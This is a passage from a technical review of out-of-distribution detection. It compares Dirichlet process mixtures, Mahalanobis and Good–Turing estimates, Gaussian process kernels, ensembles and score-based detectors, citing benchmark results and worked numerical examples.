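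A Dirichlet process mixture has an advantage over a Gaussian process because it models where the inputs lie. When Grefsrud and colleagues made the two classes identical, a case in which the Gaussian process had failed, the mixture was the only one of their six methods that stayed highly uncertain on distant inputs. Oddly, on one of the other datasets, its uncertainty far from the data rose as training data was added, perhaps because of numerical errors in very small densities.

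### A familiar distance score in Bayesian form

People who build OOD detectors rarely compute this probability. A common alternative takes the features that a neural network extracts from an image and measures how far they lie from the features of each training class. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between features. Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version in 2021:

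C(x) = max over k of [MD₀(x) − MD_k(x)]

MD_k is the squared distance to the centre of class k, measured with one covariance shared by all classes. MD₀ is the squared distance to the centre of all the training data, measured with their overall covariance. A low score marks an input as suspicious. In the worked example the overall variance is 26, so the input at 13 scores 64/26 − 9 = −6.5.

Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* that this score approximates the Dirichlet process calculation when clusters share a covariance. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant, so the logarithm of p(x | cluster k) / p(x) is about half of MD₀ − MD_k, plus a constant. The approximation leaves out two corrections. One comes from uncertainty about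 each cluster's centre and shrinks as the cluster gains members. The other shrinks as the clusters become tight compared with the spread of the whole dataset. At x = 13, the exact log ratio is −1.57 and the score-based approximation is −1.64.

Finally, the Bayesian calculation sums over all the clusters, whereas the score uses only the best one. The two can differ by up to log K, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, so the theorem alone does not guarantee close agreement. But the difference is large only when many classes fit an input about equally well, and Linderman and colleagues found that the two scores agreed closely on real image features.

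### What richer mixtures gain

The simple score might be improved by relaxing the proof's assumption that all classes have the same covariance. Linderman and colleagues showed that the covariances of the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, differ by more than sampling error can explain. Their hierarchical models give each class its own covariance but pull it towards a common one, with a strength estimated from the data. The "full" variant estimates every variance and correlation. The "diagonal" variant drops the correlations, and the "coupled diagonal" variant adds a single factor per class that scales all its variances together.

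They compared these models on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides out-of-distribution images into near (similar to the training images) and far. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, first for near images and then for far ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.36 / 91.80 | 80.33 / 78.88 | 75.80 / 86.30 |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 89.83 / 92.42 | 80.17 / 82.97 | 80.03 / 92.59 |
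| Mixture, shared covariance | 89.83 / 92.42 | 80.17 / 82.98 | 79.28 / 92.70 |
| Mixture, full | 90.63 / 93.50 | 79.22 / 81.20 | 70.66 / 86.31 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 89.14 / 90.86 | 79.22 / 82.88 | 80.60 / 90.85 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 88.30 / 90.70 | 78.05 / 79.29 | 80.98 / 90.72 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the full model beat the simple score by 0.80 points on near images. Each result had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points over three training runs, so this small gain is probably real. On CIFAR-100 the richer models gained nothing, and on ImageNet the full model did more than nine points worse than the simple score. With 768 features, each class's covariance has 295,296 separate entries, and Linderman and colleagues suspect that the model overfits when estimating them.

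A user would have to choose among these variants before seeing any foreign images. Accuracy on familiar ImageNet photographs would not have helped, because it was nearly the same for the worst mixture on near images (the full model, at 76.8%) and the best (the coupled diagonal model, at 76.5%).

Linderman and colleagues call the approach promising and their results "nuanced". They acknowledge that the full model is prone to overfitting and that the features within each class aren't guaranteed to be Gaussian. They conclude that such models can give accurate outlier probabilities if the features are roughly Gaussian. But the benchmark doesn't test those probabilities, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, which α doesn't affect.

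### Judging a whole batch

A single strange photograph could be a corrupted file or the first example of a new class, and its score doesn't indicate which. Denti, Cappozzo and Greselin (2020) address this in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Semiparametric Model for Novelty Detection with Robust Prior Information* by examining a batch of test items together. Their model, Brand, first estimates the centre and covariance of each known class from its most tightly packed members, so that a few mislabelled training items don't distort the estimates.

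Brand then describes the test batch as a mixture of the J known classes and a novelty term:

p(y) = π₁ N(y; class 1) + … + π_J N(y; class J) + π₀ f(y)

The density f is itself a Dirichlet process mixture, so the user doesn't have to specify how many new classes there are or what they look like. The user treats a cluster within f as a new class if it contains many test items, and treats the items as outliers if it contains only a few.

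The modeller still sets a prior weight a₀ for novelty, and the weights for the known classes add up to 1. With a₀ = 0.1, the expected share of novel items is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. But this prior counts for only about as much as one observation, so a large batch of test items largely overrides it. If 20 of 100 test items clearly fit no known class, the estimated share becomes 20.1/101.1, or 19.9%.

That makes Brand less dependent on its novelty setting than the one-item rule, but Brand needs a batch of inputs. Denti and colleagues give the example of a new species in an ecosystem, whose first few members look like noise until a later, larger sample reveals a species. They also think domain experts will always have to judge whether a cluster is a real class. Brand is much less useful to a system that has to act on the first strange input.

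### How often new categories should turn up

Before anyone looks at x, the densities drop out of the sequential rule and the chance of a new cluster is

α / (α + n)

In a Dirichlet process mixture with concentration parameter α, the prior probability that the next item starts a new cluster is α/(α + n), where n is the number of items already seen. For α = 1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.1%. The probability depends on the data only through n, so it is the same whether the 1,000 items fall into two clusters or five hundred.

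Navarro and Kemp (2017) illustrate the problem with a box of chocolates in *None of the above*, a study of how people recognise new categories. If someone draws three chocolates of one kind and one of another, the box may well hold only two kinds. If all four are different, a fifth kind seems likely. A Dirichlet process with a fixed α gives a new kind the same probability in both cases. Navarro and Kemp found in experiments that people do take into account how often each kind has appeared.

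At Bletchley Park in the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate that uses the number of categories seen exactly once. Suppose a wildlife camera has taken 1,000 photographs, and 200 of them each show a species that appears in no other photograph. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is the number of species seen once divided by the number of photographs, M₁/n = 200/1,000, or 20%. This is the share of photographs whose species would be new if the other 999 were the only ones taken.

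The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 200. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, about one species should appear exactly once among 1,000 photographs, but 200 do, so α is far too small. Fitting α to the data closes only part of the gap. If the photographs show 300 species altogether, the most likely α is about 145, which raises the chance of a new species to 13%. It rises no further because the fitted α depends on the frequencies only through the total number of species, not on how many appear exactly once.

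### Pitman–Yor and the recovery of Good–Turing

The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter, the discount d, which lies between 0 and 1. Each existing cluster gives up d of its weight, so that N_k becomes N_k − d, and the new cluster collects what they give up:

chance of a new cluster = (α + dK) / (α + n)

Under the Pitman–Yor rule, the chance of a new kind rises with the number of kinds already seen. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the chance is 40% after four chocolates of two kinds and 60% after four of different kinds. Navarro and Kemp recount Sandy Zabell's derivation of the rule from three assumptions: every sequence of labels is possible, the chance of an old category depends only on its own count and n, and the chance of a new one depends only on K and n. The derivation applies when at least two categories are present. Setting d = 0 gives the Dirichlet process.

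Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) showed in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* that this rule and Good–Turing agree in large samples. When the data come from a Pitman–Yor process with d above 0, the share of clusters with exactly one member approaches d, so M₁ is close to dK. As n grows, the effect of α disappears and the chance of a new cluster approaches dK/n, which is close to M₁/n. For the wildlife camera, d is about 200/300, and with α = 1 the formula gives 201/1,001, or 20.1%.

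Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, strengthened this to an exact match at every sample size for the original form of Good's estimate, which uses expected counts instead of the observed counts in the familiar version. Conversely, the Good–Turing estimate can be interpreted as a Bayesian estimate whose prior comes from the sample (*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, 2022).

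This is the best case so far for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to learn about the unfamiliar. The data contain information about what is missing from them, and a model with a suitable prior extracts it. The answer doesn't come from the prior alone, because a method without such a prior gives the same answer.

However, all these estimates assume that the next item comes from the same source as the earlier ones. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition precise. It turns the Good–Turing count into a test for new labels that needs no prior, only exchangeability, which means that reordering the items doesn't change their joint probability. The paper distinguishes this from OOD detection, where test items may follow a different distribution. In a training set of 500 cats and 500 dogs, no class occurs only once,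 so Good–Turing puts the chance of a new class at zero. But the set contains only cats and dogs because someone chose to photograph them, and the classifier may still encounter airplanes in use.

### Why rare kinds are hard to estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds absent from a sample. Good–Turing can estimate it to within a small absolute error, but if the estimate is 0.1% with an error of 0.1 percentage points, new kinds might appear once in a thousand items or once in a million. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that even with a stable source, no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

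The proof uses populations that are almost impossible to tell apart. The probabilities of successive kinds start as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but after some point each is split between two kinds, one getting a quarter of it and the other three quarters. The populations differ only in which kind in each pair gets the larger share. If a sample contains every kind up to and including the first member of some pair, and none after it, it could have come from either arrangement of that pair. The missing masses under the two arrangements are in the ratio 7 to 5. Any estimator gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Such samples are uncommon, but their probability doesn't shrink to zero as the sample size grows.

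Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, later found a simpler proof using tools from Bayesian nonparametrics. Good–Turing does achieve a small relative error if we assume that the probabilities of rare kinds fall off slowly, roughly as a power law. A Pitman–Yor process with d above 0 builds in that assumption, so the accuracy of its estimates for very rare kinds depends on whether the assumption holds.

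### Clusters that aren't there

The probability of a new cluster is useful for novelty detection only if clusters correspond to real categories. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that they may not, because even with unlimited data from a finite number of components, the posterior doesn't converge to the true number. The result covers Dirichlet process mixtures and most standard families of component distributions. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) later generalised it.

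This follows from the sequential rule. Suppose all n items come from one Gaussian cluster, and the model has the right shape and variance for it. Averaged over the items, the odds that a particular item sits in a cluster of its own are about α/n. Any of the n items could be the isolated one, so the total odds of a spurious one-item cluster stay near α however large n becomes. With α = 1, the correct single-cluster answer can't get much more than half the posterior probability. The model may still describe the overall density of the data very well, since a tiny extra cluster hardly changes it.

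Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, reply that the spurious clusters come from holding α fixed, which practitioners seldom do. With a prior on α, the posterior for α moves towards zero as data accumulate, and so does the probability of spurious clusters. They proved that the number of clusters then converges to the true number in cases where it does not with a fixed α.

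Their general theorem holds only if the clusters have bounded ranges that don't overlap and the model has exactly the right shape for them. They expect that if that shape is even slightly wrong, the number of clusters would grow without limit, because the model would keep adding clusters to correct it. The improvement is also slow, because the penalty on extra clusters grows only with the logarithm of n.

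Learning α also changes the alarm threshold. In the worked example, the probability of two clusters among 100 items is highest when α is about 0.2. Using that value lowers the probability of a new cluster at x = 13 from 8.8% to 1.9%. This is reasonable if new items come from the same source as the old ones. Otherwise, the detector has become less sensitive only because its training set had few classes.

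## The objection that the prior decides where there are no data

The warnings described in the last two sections depend on the model's settings as well as on the data. Lowering α can make a Dirichlet process mixture flag fewer inputs, and lengthening a Gaussian process's length scale can narrow its error bars far from the training data. Sceptics argue that making a model more flexible cannot remove this dependence, because only the prior determines the uncertainty where there are no data.

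### The argument in four steps

1. Data constrain a model only where they bear on it. An observation at one input changes the prediction at another only if the prior ties the two function values together.
2. Elsewhere the posterior is the same as the prior, including whatever the prior assumed.
3. A flexible prior admits more hypotheses, but flexibility doesn't determine how those hypotheses should differ far from the data.
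4. Large uncertainty outside the support is therefore a modelling choice. The model hasn't discovered that the input is unfamiliar.

The prior matters even in step 1, because it determines which inputs the data are informative about. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) gives the simple example of a linear classifier, which can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, no matter how far the input is from every training point.

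Adding hypotheses doesn't avoid step 3. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position* that disagreement among M models can add at most log M to the uncertainty of a prediction. A larger set of models raises that limit, but the models may still agree. They write that disagreement measures conflict among the hypotheses already in the set, "not ignorance about missing ones".

### One observation under three kernels

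The Gaussian process example had one observation at x = 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. For any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the posterior variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01, so it is easy to change the kernel and keep everything else. One alternative is the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 10 instead of 1. Another is a periodic kernel with period 1, which suits functions that repeat:

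k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)))

| Kernel | Mean at x = 3, if y = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 3 | Standard deviation at x = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 10 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Periodic, period 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation at x = 3 varies by a factor of ten across the rows, although the data are the same. Under the periodic kernel, 3 is at the same point in the cycle as 0, so the observation at 0 applies fully there. The input 3.5 is half a cycle from 3, and the model is as uncertain there as at 0.5. All three models are nonparametric and calculated exactly, so neither property helps us choose between them.

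### What more data could settle

The single observation can't favour any of the three kernels. Under each of them, y has mean 0 and variance 1.01, so each gives the observed value the same probability. Anyone who was equally confident in the three before the observation would still be equally confident after it.

More measurements near 0 would help. Suppose that y = 1 at x = 0, and that a measurement at x = 0.5 gives −1. The kernel with length scale 10 predicts 0.99 there with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the result is 13 standard deviations away and effectively rules that kernel out. Under length scale 1 it is 3.8 standard deviations away, and under the periodic kernel only 1.1. (A measurement at x = 3 would be more direct, but then 3 would no longer be unfamiliar.)

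Some differences between kernels have no effect on the training data at all. The probability of the training outputs depends only on the kernel's values at pairs of training inputs, so two kernels that match on those pairs fit equally well however much they differ elsewhere. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs such kernels by multiplying an ordinary kernel c by an amplitude:

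k(x, x′) = a(x) a(x′) c(x, x′)

The amplitude is 1 wherever there are training data and can take any value elsewhere. If c is the kernel with length scale 1, the standard deviation at x = 3 is 5.00 when a(3) = 5 and 0.10 when a(3) = 0.1. Data between 0 and 1 can't change the odds between these two models.

Kernels in everyday use have a similar problem. The Matérn kernels are a standard family whose functions are rougher than those of the squared-exponential kernel. The simplest is s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), where s² is the variance and ℓ is the range. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) recounts the well-known result that, for inputs of one to three dimensions, ever denser measurements in a bounded region determine only a combination of the variance and the range, which for this kernel is s²/ℓ.

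The settings s² = ℓ = 1 and s² = ℓ = 100 have the same ratio. With dense, noise-free data between 0 and 1, they give standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.45 at input 1.1, but 1.00 and 4.06 at input 10. The data therefore determine the error bars fairly well just outside the region, but further out the error bars depend on the prior.

The limit depends on the dimension. *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020) notes that the two parameters can be separated in five or more dimensions, and *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in ℝ⁴* (2026) extends this to four.

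The spread of the data also matters. *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics* (2011) explains that data can determine the range well when the range is small compared with the sampled region. A geologist who doesn't know how quickly ore varies therefore learns more from boreholes spread across a valley than from the same number in one field. Applying that estimate to the next valley still assumes that ore varies in the same way there.

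### Exact inference with very wide neural networks

Neural networks also have priors over functions, although people usually don't write them down. If we give every weight a random value, the network computes a random function. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, this function becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies). We can then calculate the posterior exactly.

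D'Angelo and Henning used this connection to test whether a correct posterior would detect unfamiliar inputs. They begin with a thought experiment in which the model class contains only two functions, g and h, that differ at every input. The data come from g within a bounded region. They soon rule out h, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including far outside the region. This does no harm if g is right everywhere, but the data only show that it is right inside the region.

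The main test used 20 training points drawn from two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With a squared-exponential kernel, the uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the uncertainty did not follow the input density p(x), although the model still fitted the training task well.

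A ReLU network without bias terms shows how this can happen. Multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten, and its output at the origin is always zero. Such a model is certain about the origin before it has any data, and here the origin lies in the empty gap between the clusters. The networks in the experiment did have bias terms, which soften the effect. More generally, according to D'Angelo and Henning, the ReLU kernel doesn't act like a density estimate because its prior variance changes from place to place and its values don't correspond to distances between inputs.

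They repeated the test with data on two concentric rings. The empty centre and the gap between the rings should both count as unfamiliar, but the ReLU model's uncertainty was too low there to flag them.

To check whether infinite networks were a special case, D'Angelo and Henning also sampled from the posteriors of finite ones. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but much more accurate than the usual approximations. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty looked much like that of the infinite network. These networks missed strange inputs even with a nearly exact posterior, which counts against the optimists' explanation that Bayesian networks miss them because people approximate the posterior crudely.

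On the two clusters, changing the activation function to cosine, which gives a kernel close to the squared-exponential one, made the uncertainty follow the data. On the rings, only the squared-exponential kernel and networks of bump-shaped units left enough uncertainty in the centre and the gap to flag them. An earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), acknowledges that its evidence comes only from low-dimensional problems. But a counterexample in two dimensions is enough to refute the claim that correct Bayesian inference always gives good warnings.

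### A better model that gives no warning

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether choosing the model that predicts best also produces sensible warnings about unfamiliar inputs. They compared a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one on a sine wave, using 35 training points at inputs between 0 and 12.5, or about two full cycles.

The periodic kernel predicted better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out points against 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel, though both figures varied a good deal between runs. Its log marginal likelihood was also higher, at −23.5 against −27.6, so the usual method of choosing a kernel would select it. But its error bars stay narrow however far the input is from the data, because each new cycle looks like the ones it has fitted. The squared-exponential model's error bars widen soon after 12.5.

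D'Angelo and Henning conclude that generalising well can conflict with warning about unfamiliar inputs. Prior knowledge improves predictions by excluding functions that the modeller thinks implausible, but those are often the functions whose disagreement would have produced a warning.

The periodic model may not be at fault. If the wave continues forever, the model's confidence at input 100 is justified and the other model's warning is a false alarm. If the wave stops at 20, the periodic model fails without warning. We can't tell which will happen from data that end at 12.5. The cartoon cat raised the same problem, since giving no warning was right only because the label happened to be correct.

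### Uncertainty that familiar data cannot remove

Young gives an example in which no amount of ordinary training data removes any epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often describe it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. An input X is either 0 or 1, and all the training data have X = 0, where each label is the result of a fair coin toss. The label at X = 1 always equals J, the result of a single hidden toss of another fair coin.

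The training labels carry no information about J, so after a million of them the uncertainty about the label at X = 1 is still log 2, or one bit. All of it is epistemic by the mutual-information measure, since knowing J would remove it. A single observation at X = 1 would also remove it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

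The theorem shows that the uncertainty persists, but the prior on J determines its size. A modeller who was 90% sure that J = 1 would report 0.47 bits instead of 1, and no amount of data at X = 0 would correct that figure either.

A few training points from the other region reduce the uncertainty less than one might hope. Suppose the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, and one training point in a million has X = 1. Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains until there are about 780,000 training points.

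In a Gaussian process version of the example, adding training data from the familiar range even increased the epistemic uncertainty about an input outside it. Two kernels were identical between −3 and 3 but had different amplitudes outside that range, so data from within it could not show which kernel was right. At input 4, the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of kernel rose from 0.0115 with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32, because the extra data narrowed each kernel's predictive distribution there and the two distributions overlapped less.

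One could reply that "reducible" only meant reducible by some data, perhaps from elsewhere. Young accepts this but argues that many systems are built on the narrower meaning. An active-learning system, for instance, may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from its usual source. In the coin example, it would collect data forever and learn nothing about J.

### What ensembles measure

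Young also proves two theorems, each under restrictive assumptions, about the common practice of reading epistemic uncertainty off the disagreement among several trained networks.

One theorem covers networks trained on a very large number of simulated datasets to output the correct Bayesian prediction for any dataset. It assumes that the network can represent this prediction, that no other prediction scores as well, and that training reaches it from every random start. It also assumes that the measure of disagreement between networks is bounded, continuous, and zero when they agree. Under these assumptions, disagreement falls to zero even when the true epistemic uncertainty doesn't. In the coin example, all the networks agree because each learns to answer 50%, the correct answer.

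Young checked this with ensembles of eight small networks, on a version in which the label at X = 1 matched J 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 (in units where one bit is 0.693). The networks' measured disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The total uncertainty of the prediction would still be high, so a detector that used the total could raise an alarm, but the ensemble loses the ability to tell J apart from an ordinary coin toss.

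The other theorem is about a linear model with more weights than training points, noise-free data, and gradient descent from random starting weights with variance α². Training changes only those combinations of weights that affect the fit to the training data, and the rest keep their starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x\* is therefore

α² ‖P x\*‖²

where P picks out the part of x\* that no training input shares. Exact Bayesian inference with prior variance τ² on the weights gives τ² ‖P x\*‖², the same formula with τ in place of α. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the reported variance, and the data have no say in it. In effect, the random starting values are the prior.

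Ordinary ensembles fall between these cases. Neither theorem describes them exactly, because their networks are nonlinear, stop training early and are trained on only one dataset. Still, the theorems show that disagreement among the networks can't be treated as a measure of epistemic uncertainty without first considering how they were trained.

### Replies to the objection

**Priors are supposed to carry knowledge about inputs outside the training data.** Daylight hours in a given town repeat every year, so a model trained on two years of them should be confident about the tenth. I think D'Angelo and Henning's periodic kernel is Bayesian modelling working as intended wherever the modeller has such knowledge. But safety researchers often worry about inputs that nobody anticipated, like the pet that was missing from the cleaning robot's training data.

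Choosing a vague prior doesn't solve this, because the effect depends on the model. A larger prior variance widens a Gaussian process's error bars far from the data, but a vaguer prior on cluster centres made the Dirichlet process mixture flag fewer inputs near the known clusters.

Such knowledge is also hard to express with neural networks, because the prior is on the weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares two ways of parameterising a network, whose typical interval widths outside the training range were 0.094 and 0.048. The paper counts the wider intervals as an improvement because they are more cautious, but caution alone doesn't make them accurate.

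Some researchers therefore specify the prior on the functions themselves. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, adjust a network's activation functions until its random functions resemble those of a chosen prior. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that models with a ReLU prior became confident between clusters of training data, where their predictions were inaccurate, while models with a prior built from random features with a set length scale stayed uncertain there. These methods give modellers more control, but D'Angelo and Henning note that the methods they reviewed enforce the chosen behaviour only in a region specified in advance. This is a problem when the aim is to handle unanticipated inputs, which may fall outside that region.

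*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places a Dirichlet process prior on the distribution that produced the data, rather than a prior on the network's weights, and argues that this preserves uncertainty wherever there are no observations. The process needs a base distribution, which encodes what the modeller expects unseen data to look like. The modeller therefore still has to make an assumption, but one about data may be easier to judge than one about weights.

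**A modeller can average over kernels or learn them.** One who is unsure which kernel to use can put a prior on several and let the data reweight them. This helps with differences that affect the training data, such as length scales of 1 and 10. On the sine wave, however, it would remove most of the warning, because the gap in log marginal likelihood would shift equal starting weights to about 98% on the periodic kernel.

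Averaging over length scales doesn't add disagreement at distant inputs either. Young found that two kernels with the same variance but different length scales make the same prediction far from the data, since both return to the prior there. If two kernels match on every pair of training inputs, their weights never change, so the average depends on the weights the modeller initially gave them.

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. Common choices fade to zero as that difference grows, so the model returns to its prior uncertainty far from the training data. Supporters can fairly call this a sensible default that needs no list of possible surprises. It is still a modelling choice, though, and the most popular stationary kernel doesn't fully produce this behaviour.

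In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) prove a result about the squared-exponential kernel, also called Gaussian. If the training inputs fill even a small region ever more densely, the variance tends to zero throughout any bounded region, however far it extends beyond the data. This holds with or without noise. The functions this kernel allows are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere, just as two points determine a straight line. They add that fitting the length scale doesn't help, because a change that makes the variance shrink more slowly far from the data also makes it shrink more slowly near the data.

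For noise-free data in one dimension, they give an explicit bound on the variance. With length scale 1, it implies that 50 measurements between 0 and 1 bring the standard deviation at x = 3 below 0.2, and 60 bring it below 0.001. Noise makes the effect far weaker. With a noise variance of 0.01, reducing the variance at x = 10 by even 1% would take more than 10³¹ measurements between 0 and 1, so the earlier figure of 1.00 after a million points still holds. The danger is greatest when the data are precise and the input is a few length scales away from them.

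Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, proved that under Matérn kernels the variance at an input can shrink to zero only if training points come arbitrarily close to it. They also proved that the squared-exponential kernel lacks this property. Karvonen and Oates recommend a fairly rough Matérn kernel as the default, though they accept that the squared-exponential kernel often works well. A modeller can therefore choose a kernel that guarantees some uncertainty will remain in a gap, but the amount still depends on the kernel's variance and range parameters, which it may not be possible to estimate separately even from dense data.

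Every method needs some assumption, which limits what the objection can achieve. A detector based on distance needs a measure of distance, and one based on density depends on the choice of coordinates. Aldomà and colleagues propose adding a model of p(x) to the usual predictive uncertainty, so that the system also estimates how plausible the input is, but they acknowledge that such models are hard to learn for images and text. The objection shows only that Bayesian inference also relies on assumptions, and gives no reason to prefer their assumptions to those of a kernel.

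### How far the objection reaches

The objection refutes the claim that a correct posterior will automatically flag unfamiliar inputs. An OOD benchmark is therefore a poor test of how well someone has approximated a posterior. D'Angelo and Henning point out that judging an approximation this way requires knowing how the exact posterior would have scored. Grünefeld and colleagues make a similar point, and compare their estimates directly with careful samples from the posterior.

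Bayesian uncertainty can still be useful for detection. If the prior is roughly right, as it often is for ore between boreholes, a wide error bar reflects what the data leave uncertain. Even a kernel with no clear justification can do well on a particular test. In D'Angelo and Henning's experiments on handwritten digits, the infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.995, slightly above the best squared-exponential kernel at 0.990. But the points of lowest uncertainty they found in slices through the space of images barely resembled digits. The high score therefore doesn't show that the model's uncertainty would be reliable on other kinds of input.

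Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, provide more favourable evidence. With at most 5,000 training images of digits or everyday objects, their Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. Raina and Schmah suggest that Bayesian networks are especially valuable with so little data because they can incorporate prior information. If so, the prior contributed to the better results, which is compatible with the objection but shows that the prior's influence can be helpful.

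## Detecting unfamiliar inputs directly, by scores, distances and densities

A Gaussian process signals that an input is unfamiliar only as a by-product of predicting outputs, and the strength of the signal depends on the prior. Many researchers prefer to ignore the posterior and design a score specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs. They look for a score, computed from a trained classifier or a model of the inputs, that differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They don't require the detector to account for the model's uncertainty, and they judge it only by its results on test images.

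### Scores from the classifier's output

Write f_c(x) for a classifier's raw score, or logit, for class c. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is then

softmax score = max over c of exp(f_c(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

This score depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 for cat and 5 for dog give the same 99.3% as logits of 2 and −3. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this task in 2020, keeps the overall level:

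energy = −log Σ exp(f_c(x))

The two inputs have energies of −10.0 and −2.0, and higher energy suggests a less familiar input. If cats and dogs usually produce a top logit near 10, the second input's energy is unusually high. But an airplane whose tail fins produce a cat logit of 12 would look more familiar than most cats. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it never requires the classifier to give airplanes low logits.

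### Distances in feature space

Just before the logits, a network reduces an image to a list of numbers, its features z(x). D'Angelo and Henning's Gaussian processes failed on digits partly because distances between pixels don't match differences in content, and distances between features often match them better. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

min over c of (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

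Here μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and Σ is the covariance within classes. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 2 units from the class average then has a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second. (The relative version of this score is the one that approximates a Dirichlet process mixture.)

Nearest-neighbour detectors don't assume that each class forms a single rounded cluster. They store the features of the training images and measure the distance to the k-th closest, z_(k):

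‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

If every cat in the training set is either black or white, the cats' features may form two clumps. The class average falls in the gap between them, so an input there gets the Mahalanobis score of a typical cat. The same input has a large nearest-neighbour distance, which is the better result if inputs in the gap really are unfamiliar. But the nearest-neighbour method takes more memory and time than the Mahalanobis score, because it stores and searches all the training features.

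### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure gives the model foreign images during training and rewards it for being unsure about them. Training minimises

average of −log p(y | x) over familiar examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(c | x′) over outliers x′

where K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second average is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability. With two classes, an outlier contributes 0.69 if the model is evenly split and 2.31 if it gives one class 99%.

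Vision-language models offer a way to describe the unfamiliar in words. These models learn from captioned pictures to place images and phrases in one space, so a detector can compare a photograph with the name of anything. The method called MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the familiar class names. NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, which name things outside the familiar classes:

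familiar share = Σ a(x, familiar name) / [Σ a(x, familiar name) + Σ a(x, negative label)]

Here a(x, t) = exp(similarity / 0.01), so a small difference in similarity changes a(x, t) by a large factor. Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb, a small striped fish, has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray", a familiar class, and 0.28 to its own name. If "Denison barb" is on the list, the familiar share is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, and the detector flags the fish. If the closest negative label is "bicycle", at 0.15, the familiar share is above 99.9%, and the detector misses it. The list is therefore an assumption about which foreign inputs will appear, much as a prior is.

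### Where the OpenOOD benchmark stands

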